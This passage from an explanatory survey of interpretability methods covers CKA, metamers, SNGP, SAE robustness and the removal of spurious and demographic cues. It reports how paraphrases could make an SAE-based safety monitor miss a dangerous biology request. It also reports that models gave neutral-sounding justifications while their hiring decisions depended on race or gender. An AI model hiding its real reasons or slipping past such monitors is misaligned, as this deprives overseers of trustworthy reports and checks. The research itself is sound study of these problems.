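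| A, B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C, D | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, D | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, D | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The distances in this invented network correlate at 0.97 with the scanner column and at −0.29 with the condition column, so the network arranges X-rays by scanner.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations for the same inputs, for example from two networks. Let **X** and **Y** be tables with one row of activations for each input. The table **K** = **XX**ᵀ then lists how alike each pair of inputs is in the first network, and **L** = **YY**ᵀ does the same for the second. After centring, which subtracts the average activation, the score is

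$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_c L_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_c K_c)\,\mathrm{tr}(L_c L_c)}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

A CKA of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities, but the activations themselves can differ. Suppose a new scanner added (2, 0, 0) to the activation of every X-ray in the toy layer from the first section. Centring would remove this shift, so the CKA between the old and new activations would be 1. But the probe that predicts a drain whenever the first number exceeds 2 would now predict one in nearly every image.

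### High scores without real similarity

CKA can be high even for activations that are unrelated to each other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the standard version of the score rises with a network's width, the number of activations in a layer. If two networks produced only independent, evenly spread noise, with *d* activations for each of *n* inputs, their CKA would be about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for layers of 100 activations and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that, with real activations, adding noise or mismatching the inputs also raised the standard score.

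Deeper networks also have more chances of getting a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two of 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each input's activation in one network with a random input's activation in the other, compute the score, and repeat this many times to learn what scores chance alone produces. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones. If a researcher reports the best match over all layers, they also have to take the best match over all layers in each shuffled run.

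Researchers have also corrected the CKA formula, but *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method of estimating CKA from a limited sample is right on average. The paper proposes a related distance that can be estimated without this bias.

A harder problem is that all these scores give the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose one network encodes the scanner as +10 or −10 in one number and the state of the lung as +1 or −1 in another. A second network encodes the scanner the same way but has no information about the lung. Their CKA on the four X-rays above is 0.99995.

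Trained networks do behave like this. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and found that some features took up much more of the representation than others, depending on how simple they were and when the network learned them. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks that perform both an easy and a hard task can look very similar to networks that perform only the easy one. They look similar because both compute the easy feature, but the similarity doesn't show that one of them also performs the hard task. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) recommends no single score and treats comparing activations and comparing outputs as two partial views. Comparing the X-ray networks' diagnoses would reveal the difference at once.

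### Relevant differences that disappear

Average scores can also miss particular inputs that a network does not distinguish. Researchers look for these cases by constructing inputs that a person would classify differently but the network treats as the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested an image classifier that can run backwards, recovering an image from the numbers in its last layer. That layer contains as many numbers as the image, but only 1,000 of them determine the classification, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards to generate the matching image. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities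 as the first.

This network misclassified 29.5% of test images, about the same as the 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard design. The researchers also adjusted an image in small steps to produce closely matching outputs in ResNet152, a larger network that can't run backwards. The fault therefore isn't limited to reversible networks.

In a simpler experiment where the right answer was known exactly, a network classified points in 100 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction, by following a path through regions that contained no test points.

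The reversible network also shows why it matters which activations one measures. Its full last layer never represents two different images identically, because the network could not run backwards if it did. A probe could still read the information about the second image from this layer, but that information is in activations that don't affect the classification. The left-hand inequality therefore holds for the whole layer but not for the part that determines the answer.

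Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It rewards a network for putting enough information into the 1,000 numbers to predict the label, but gives little reward for including further evidence once the predictions are good. Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, while the main network learns to make this classifier fail. This pushes information about the label out of the unused numbers and into the 1,000 used for prediction. Their proof that this works on altered images relies on assumptions, including that the alterations don't make the unused numbers more informative about the label.

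Fixing instability can make merging worse. Adversarial training, a common defence against tiny malicious changes to an image, teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original. But a person may see a different digit in some of those images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that changes that alter the true answer fooled networks with this training more easily than networks without it. The training enforces the right-hand inequality with the wrong *d*, because it measures distance by changes in pixels.

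### Would a person merge the same inputs?

To recognise the same dog from two angles, a network has to treat some different images alike. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people treat those images alike too. They borrowed the idea of metamers from vision research, where the word means physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical to a person.

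To make a model metamer, researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until its activations at one stage of a network nearly matched those of a real photograph. Later stages depend only on earlier ones, so their activations nearly matched too, and the network gave the metamer the same label as the photograph. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If the network discarded only information that people also discard, people should have recognised the images.

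People often recognised metamers from the early stages. But recognition declined from stage to stage in all ten networks, and by the last stages it was close to guessing, with many of the images looking like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words and image networks trained without labels gave the same result. Training networks to depend less on texture and more on shape made no difference.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, although they remained harder to recognise than real photographs. Feather and colleagues began with noise and tested whether the result resembled the original, whereas Jacobsen looked for small, deliberate changes that turn one category into another. A network can improve on one test and get worse on the other, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Jacobsen's. Among adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues also found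 no significant link between how well a network resisted malicious changes and how recognisable its metamers were.

It's unclear how much metamers matter in practice, since people don't normally give a network noise designed to match a photograph. Metamers are also only a sample of the images that a network represents in the same way. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search method and found images that are further from the original than metamers are, but much easier for other networks to recognise. So a late layer can represent both recognisable and unrecognisable images in the same way as the original, and the search method affects which kind is found.

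Still, much of what the metamers reveal seems unnecessary for the task. When people failed to recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually failed too. And when *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adjusted images to match the late layers of several networks at once, the images became natural-looking and recognisable. Each network apparently discards some information that the others keep. An inspector could therefore check whether several networks represent two inputs similarly.

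### How far is this input from anything familiar?

Merging can also make a network confident in a wrong answer. A network trained to distinguish collapsed lungs from healthy ones can do so without representing feet, so its activation for an X-ray of a foot may fall among those for collapsed lungs, a problem researchers call feature collapse. The network would then classify the foot as a collapsed lung with high confidence, and its later layers could not correct the mistake.

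Even without feature collapse, the usual output layer can assign high confidence to strange inputs. Its confidence depends on how far an activation lies from the boundary between two categories, regardless of how far it lies from the training examples. An activation that is far from all the training examples but well inside the "collapsed" side of the boundary will therefore get a high probability.

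Liu and colleagues worked out what a network should do instead. Let *q* be the probability that an input belongs to the kind of data the network was trained on. If nothing is known about other inputs, and the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case, the best prediction is

$$p(y\mid x) = q\,p_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x) + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{K},$$

where *K* is the number of categories. If the network would normally give a collapsed lung 90%, but there is only an even chance that the image is a chest X-ray, the probability should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. This rule is deliberately cautious. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a network that has learned about trucks shouldn't treat its first pickup truck as a complete unknown.

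To apply the rule, a network must be able to estimate how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues call this ability distance awareness. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), adds it to an ordinary network by making two changes.

One change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. How strongly an example with activation *h*ᵢ bears on a new input depends on

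$$k(h,h_i) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h-h_i\|^2\right),$$

which is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Far from every example, the model has almost nothing to go on and its uncertainty approaches its maximum.

The other change, spectral normalisation, keeps the earlier layers from merging inputs. Modern networks consist largely of blocks that add a correction to their input, and spectral normalisation limits how quickly the correction can change. If the correction changes by at most α times as much as the input, with α below 1, it can't cancel the difference between two inputs. For *m* blocks, the two-sided bound then holds with

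$$a=(1-\alpha)^m \quad\text{and}\quad b=(1+\alpha)^m.$$

With ten blocks and α = 0.1, *a* is 0.35 and *b* is 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 58, which allows almost any amount of merging or stretching. But if α were very low, the blocks would barely change their input and the network would learn little. Real networks also reduce their inputs to fewer numbers, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

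*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu et al., 2020), which introduced SNGP, shows that both of the method's changes are needed on a toy problem with points in two interlocking crescents. With only the new output layer, the network was still confident about some unfamiliar points because the earlier layers had merged them with familiar ones. With only spectral normalisation, the old output layer was still confident far from the data. When both changes were used, confidence fell with distance from the crescents, as it should. On larger tests with images and text, SNGP was better calibrated and detected unfamiliar inputs better than other single-network methods. It also needs less computation than combining the predictions of several networks, because it runs one network once for each input.

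However, spectral normalisation can't supply the right *d*. It limits how much numerical differences shrink and grow, regardless of whether they come from a faint shadow or scanner noise. Distance awareness also doesn't help if a familiar input is misleading. An X-ray with a chest drain looks like hundreds of training images, so a network that relies on the drain would treat it as familiar and remain confident.

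### When only the wording changes

The most natural way to test stability in a language model is to reword a sentence without changing its meaning. If a direction in the activations is supposed to encode whether a statement is true, the value along it should be about the same for "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris", and very different for "Paris is not the capital of France". The negation is needed because a value that never changed would pass a test that used only paraphrases.

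Probes for correct answers can fail after a small change to the input. Huang and colleagues' probe failed when only the currency format changed. Their method based on the model's known computations held up much better, so at least part of the instability came from the probe rather than the model.

The texts used to label an SAE feature all activate it, so they don't show how often the feature fails to activate when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar passages, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that also activated it.

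They tested features from a million-feature SAE for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. So most of the failures were passages that should have activated the feature.

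Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that depend on a long context, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, so these averages describe the easier cases.

An active feature labelled "harmful request" is some evidence of a harmful request, but if the feature has poor sensitivity, an inspector can't conclude from its inactivity that a request is harmless. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" fails to activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates in its place. The model's activation may still contain the general concept in that case, and the failure is in how the SAE splits up the activation.

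### Searching for the worst paraphrase

Average sensitivity doesn't measure the worst case for a particular sentence. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for that worst case in five families of small open models. They tested SAEs, which rebuild an activation, and transcoders, which are similar tools that imitate a network's feed-forward step.

They changed sentences in three ways. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. A medium change replaced every content word before the word under study, and a major change had a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations for all the variants and defined a box spanning the lowest to the highest value of each activation. Then they searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence.

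The table gives the overlap between the two sets of 20 features, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so a value of 0.5 means that about 13 of the 20 features are in both sets.

| Model and tool | Minor change | Medium change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
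| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

One example sentence was a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B were related to biology. Ladner and Althoff built a box from minor changes to the sentence, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point inside it where all four were no longer in the top eight. A safety monitor that depended on those features would have missed the request.

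But that point may not correspond to any sentence. If one paraphrase gives the activation (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither produces. When an activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, real text may never produce most of the points in the box. The experiment shows what could happen if an activation could land anywhere in the range that paraphrases cover, but not that swapping "someone" for "somebody" hides a dangerous request.

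### What the certified bound guarantees

A search finds bad cases but can't prove that there are no worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated limits that hold for every point in the box. For an SAE, they looked for the smallest δ they could prove to satisfy

$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the box},$$

which means that the SAE never gets any single number in the activation wrong by more than δ. To do this, they passed the whole box through the SAE at once, keeping track of the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Where the calculation bends, they enclosed the curve between straight lines. The resulting limit is certain to cover the worst case but may overstate it. The search supplies a figure from the other side, so the true worst case lies between the two.

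The same ranges can also guarantee that some of the most active features stay the most active. Suppose only the top two features count, and that over the box feature A ranges from 6 to 8, B from 3 to 5, C from 2 to 4 and D from 0 to 1. No other feature can reach 6, so A always stays in the top two. B can fall to 3, where C might exceed it, so B isn't guaranteed to stay. At least one of the two original features therefore always stays in the top two, and the overlap can't fall below 1/3.

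For GPT-2, the provable errors were large in every layer and grew in the later ones. The errors the search found also grew, so the increase isn't just a result of cautious arithmetic. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for one layer on whole boxes instead of single activations. The provable error fell by about 90%, but the features hardly became more stable, with only two or three of the top 20 certain to survive.

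### Was the model unstable, or the tool?

Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to the model. They reason that the retrained SAE follows the activations much more closely, so if its features still change, the activations themselves have probably changed. They add that a minor change alters GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

This is reasonable but not conclusive. A change in the most likely next word can be trivial, for example when "a" and "the" were nearly tied. WordNet synonyms can also be wrong in context, in which case the model should respond differently. Finally, only two or three features are certain to survive, but the guarantee covers the whole box, including points that no sentence reaches, so the rest may survive in practice too.

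There is also evidence that SAEs do not simply display what a model has learned. Ladner and Althoff cite findings that two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features, and that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by using real paraphrases and measuring for each one how far the raw activation moves compared with the distance between unrelated sentences, how many SAE features change, and how much the model's output changes.

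| Raw activation | SAE features | Model's output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moves | Change | Barely changes | The tool is unstable |
| Moves | Change | Barely changes | The model encodes the wording but doesn't use it here |
| Moves | Change | Changes | The model is unstable |

Confirming the middle row requires an intervention, such as transplanting the activation from the paraphrase into the run on the original sentence. If the output stays the same, the difference between the two activations didn't matter at that point. The first row also has an exception, because a small change in a direction that strongly affects later layers can matter more than a large change in another direction.

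A model's features could also change for good reason while its outputs stay stable. "Somebody" and "someone" differ in tone, so a feature that registers tone should respond to the change. A safety monitor depends on the features for danger staying active, and comparing the whole top 20 doesn't measure whether they do.

### What languages and models share

Translation changes the wording more than paraphrasing does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages. They led to a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

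The researchers used tools similar to those Ladner and Althoff tested, and they warned that their method captures only part of the model's computation. But the instability found in such tools makes similar inputs look different, so it would tend to hide shared features and is unlikely to have produced the overlap. A more serious worry is that the overlap comes from features so broad that they are active for almost any question about words, but the specific chain from "small" to "large" counts against that.

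According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a common model of reality as the networks grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparisons behind this idea with their correction for chance, and most of the apparent convergence in overall scores such as CKA disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were close together, but not in how close they were. To measure this match, the researchers found each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and counted how many were the same. The shared fraction stayed significantly above the *k*/(*n* − 1) expected by chance, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

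This kind of agreement is weaker than the two-sided bound on distances, but it could be enough for a task that depends only on finding similar cases. It doesn't show that the networks group inputs for a good reason. Two networks trained on X-rays in which drains accompany collapsed lungs could agree about which patients are alike because both place patients with drains close together.

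## How can we show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature?

Two X-ray networks that both place patients with chest drains close together evidently encode the drain, but their diagnoses may not depend on it. It is easy to run three claims together here:

- *Correlation:* the feature goes with the label in the training data. Anyone can check this by counting examples, without a model.
- *Encoding:* the network's activations carry information about the feature. A probe can check this.
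- *Use:* the network relies on the feature for its output. Only an intervention can establish this.

Suppose every patient with a collapsed lung in a set of images has a drain, and no other patient does. A network that uses only the lung and a network that uses only the drain will then give the same answer for every image, and a probe might find the drain in both. But if a researcher erases the drain from an image, only the network that uses the drain will change its diagnosis.

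Real correlations are rarely perfect, so a researcher can also look at images that show a drain without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without a drain. These images give better evidence than the correlation alone, but patients with drains also differ from other patients. For instance, they are more likely to be lying in bed, which changes how the X-ray looks.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish an intervention's average effect from its effect in a particular case. If swapping the name on 100 job applications turns five rejections into acceptances and five acceptances into rejections, the acceptance rate stays the same even though the swap changed ten decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that checks each decision for such flips. According to the paper, a flip shows influence within the model but does not establish causation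 in the world.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

An intervention can show that a model uses a feature, but not that it shouldn't. People have to judge that, and the answer depends on the task. A chest drain is irrelevant to diagnosing a collapsed lung, but a network that checks whether drains are in the right place should use it.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked language models to match race and gender with names and with professions. They treated demographic information as relevant to names and irrelevant to professions. For professions, they scored a model as unbiased if it chose every group equally often, so a model that reproduced the real share of women among nurses would count as biased. For the education that a job requires, they compared the model with official US statistics. Both standards are reasonable, but the researchers chose them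 rather than deriving them from the model.

Automatic methods still require judgment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a way to find candidate shortcut directions from the changes that further training makes to a network's weights. Users of the method must then apply "domain-informed judgment" to decide whether a direction is worth removing.

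### Removing a cue from the input

The most direct intervention removes the suspected cue from the input and leaves the right answer unchanged. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the MNLI training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a word like "not" or "never" as when it doesn't. But "The shop is closed" entails "The shop is not open", so negation alone does not justify the answer "contradiction".

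A language model proposed cues and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Ten cues passed statistical checks on the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava then screened each cue on pairs that had the cue but whose correct label was not the usual one for that cue. For example, if a model relies on negation, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often for such pairs with negation than for pairs without it.

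All ten cues passed this screening on both models. To find out whether the cues themselves caused the errors, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o make a small edit to each pair that removed the cue and kept the relation between the sentences. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the relation had survived. Failed edits went back for another attempt. For each accepted edit, they computed the shift

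$$\Delta p = p(\text{label}\mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{label}\mid \text{original pair}),$$

where "label" is the one the cue usually goes with. If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 80% to 70%, the shift is −10 points. They counted a cue as used if the average drop was statistically significant and larger than 3 points. The table gives six of the ten cues.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Models that use it |
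|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
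| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Screening alone would have wrongly suggested that RoBERTa used the other four. The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, so a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses a cue. However, that cue's average shift of 7.4 points was close to the shift for negation. Because the cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

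The confirmed effects are also somewhat uncertain. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label, so the model's answer should have changed too. Even if the model's probability for its original answer fell from 100% to 0% in all six cases, they would add only 6 points to the average shift. Faulty edits therefore can't explain a shift of 15 points, but they could explain much of a shift of 7. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their edits often removed several cues at once, so each shift is an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

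They ran the same test on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The cues were words such as "superb" and "worst", and none of the 13 they could test had a significant effect. BERT may still use such words, because each edit had to keep the review's sentiment. An edit would replace "superb" with other praise, and the model responded to the replacement in the same way.

A third task, detecting toxic online comments, shows why the test can't determine which features are irrelevant. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. Relying on those words is a clear fault if a comment is harmless and merely mentions Muslims. But the largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The method also lists these as spurious cues, although an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

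### Retraining only the last layer

Once researchers know which cues a model uses, they can try to stop it from using them. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the network's last layer, using examples where every combination of cue and label was equally common. In such data, religious words are as frequent in harmless comments as in toxic ones, so they don't help the last layer predict toxicity.

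They measured success by the model's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each a combination of label and identity (such as harmless comments that mention Muslims). This rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used human labels for the groups had reached 70.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%. The earlier layers did not change, so they still encode religion as before, and only the model's use of that information has changed.

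On the sentence pairs, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and made it no more robust. Retraining the whole model alongside a simple model that uses only the cues worked better. On HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on shared words, it raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%.

### Changing the activations instead

Some cues are hard to remove because they are spread through a whole document. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could infer ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés. The model inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages an applicant listed, and gender mainly from their activities. Deleting the name leaves much of this information in place, and deleting everything that hints at gender might also remove useful facts about the applicant.

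Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed information about race and gender from models' activations. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and asked whether to interview the applicant. All prompts included a warning against bias. In simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

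These gaps already show that the models use race and gender, because the résumés were otherwise the same. To find where the information sits, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations at each layer for White and for Black people in a separate, artificial set of texts, and did the same for men and women. They divided each entry in the difference between two averages by its usual spread, so that entries that vary widely for other reasons would not dominate. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction **u**. The neutral point *b* lies halfway between the two groups:

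$$b = \tfrac12\bigl(\langle \mathbf r_{+},\mathbf u\rangle+\langle \mathbf r_{-},\mathbf u\rangle\bigr),\qquad
\mathbf v' = \mathbf v-\bigl(\langle \mathbf v,\mathbf u\rangle-b\bigr)\mathbf u .$$

Here **r**₊ and **r**₋ are the two averages, **v** is an activation, and ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is its value along the direction. The edit sets that value to *b* and doesn't change anything at right angles to **u**. In the toy X-ray layer from the first section, the averages were (3, 1, 0) with a drain and (1, 1, 0) without one, so **u** is (1, 0, 0) and *b* is 2. An activation of (3.2, 0.5, 0.7) becomes (2, 0.5, 0.7). Ordinary ablation, a simpler edit, would set the first number to 0, which is lower than either group's average. In early tests, ordinary ablation damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

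Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token. They could do this only on the four open models, where it reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, a description of Meta had raised the racial gap from 2% to 11%, and the edit brought it close to zero.

The edit also worked on résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the gap. A college also suggests prestige and region, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks point out that the race direction came from unrelated texts, which makes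 race the more likely explanation. But if those texts also linked race with, for example, social class, the direction could partly reflect class too.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. When the models were already unbiased, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés where changing the applicant's race or gender had flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that the model still justified its decisions only on neutral-sounding grounds.

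A bias can also be visible inside the network but not in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies directions in the models' activations that change hiring rates when researchers steer along them. Applicants from different groups had different values along these directions, yet the models hired them at similar rates. Perhaps the differences were too small to change a decision, or other signals cancelled them out. Someone who checked only the activations would have reported discrimination that did not appear in the hiring rates.

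### Removing cues with sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes to look for and had labelled texts for each. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to do without such labels. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so no statistical test on the data can separate the two.

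Their method, called SHIFT, first estimates which SAE features affect the classifier's answers. A person then reads the texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant, and the researchers ablate the irrelevant ones. In a classifier built on the very small model Pythia-70M, they found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many responded to language associated with women or men.

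The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender match" is how often the predicted profession is the one that went with the person's gender in training, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gender match | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 SAE features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
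| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier had evidently also learned something about professions, and removing the gender features let it use that information. Removing 55 neurons instead of the features raised accuracy to only 75.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

Later studies have repeated the test with some success. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SAEs specialised for a narrow subject, and removing features again produced most of the improvement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a quicker way of finding the influential features gave similar or slightly better accuracy, and that gender match was still near 50%.

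*SAEBench* (2025) turned the method into an automatic benchmark for SAEs. A probe trained to detect gender, rather than a person, chooses which features to remove. This takes much less work, but it requires labels for the cue, which SHIFT was designed to avoid. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a new way of training SAEs did better on this benchmark than the standard one throughout on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B the standard SAEs did slightly better when few features were active at a time.

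In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some of their parts frozen at random values did as well as fully trained ones at several tasks, including editing a model's behaviour. Removing a cue with an SAE can therefore work even if the SAE hasn't found the concepts the model uses.

The list of features that a person inspects may also be unreliable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some models produce a few enormous activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Each SAE splits that direction into features differently, and those features dominate the importance rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained the same way, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Setting the dominant direction aside before training raised the share of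 the top 50 features that matched from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Without this correction, a person applying SHIFT to an affected model could spend most of their effort on features that another SAE would not contain.

### Association does not predict the effect of removal

Researchers often choose SAE features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. Shan and Mueller compared this with choosing features by their estimated effect on the output. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the features with the largest estimated effects weakened stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name belongs to. For education, removing the features chosen by correlation worked better, and removing those with the largest estimated effects made the bias worse.

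*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that association can't in general reveal the effect of an intervention. Suppose a layer contains two numbers that are equal for every image, because both record the drain, and the diagnosis depends only on the second. Raising the first number by 1 doesn't change the output, even though a probe on that number predicts the diagnosis perfectly and implies that the output will rise by 1. No collection of ordinary images can show which number the diagnosis depends on, because the two never differ. The proof covers any edit that, on average, moves activations in a way that natural inputs never do. For such an edit, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size, in either direction.

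Someone who has the whole network can calculate what the observations leave out. The gradient ∇*F* measures how much the output *F* would change for a tiny change in each activation, and a computer can find it with one backward pass through the network. If *H* is the activation and Δ(*H*) is the planned edit, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\bigr],$$

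averaged over prompts. In the example with two numbers, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the predicted effect is correctly zero.
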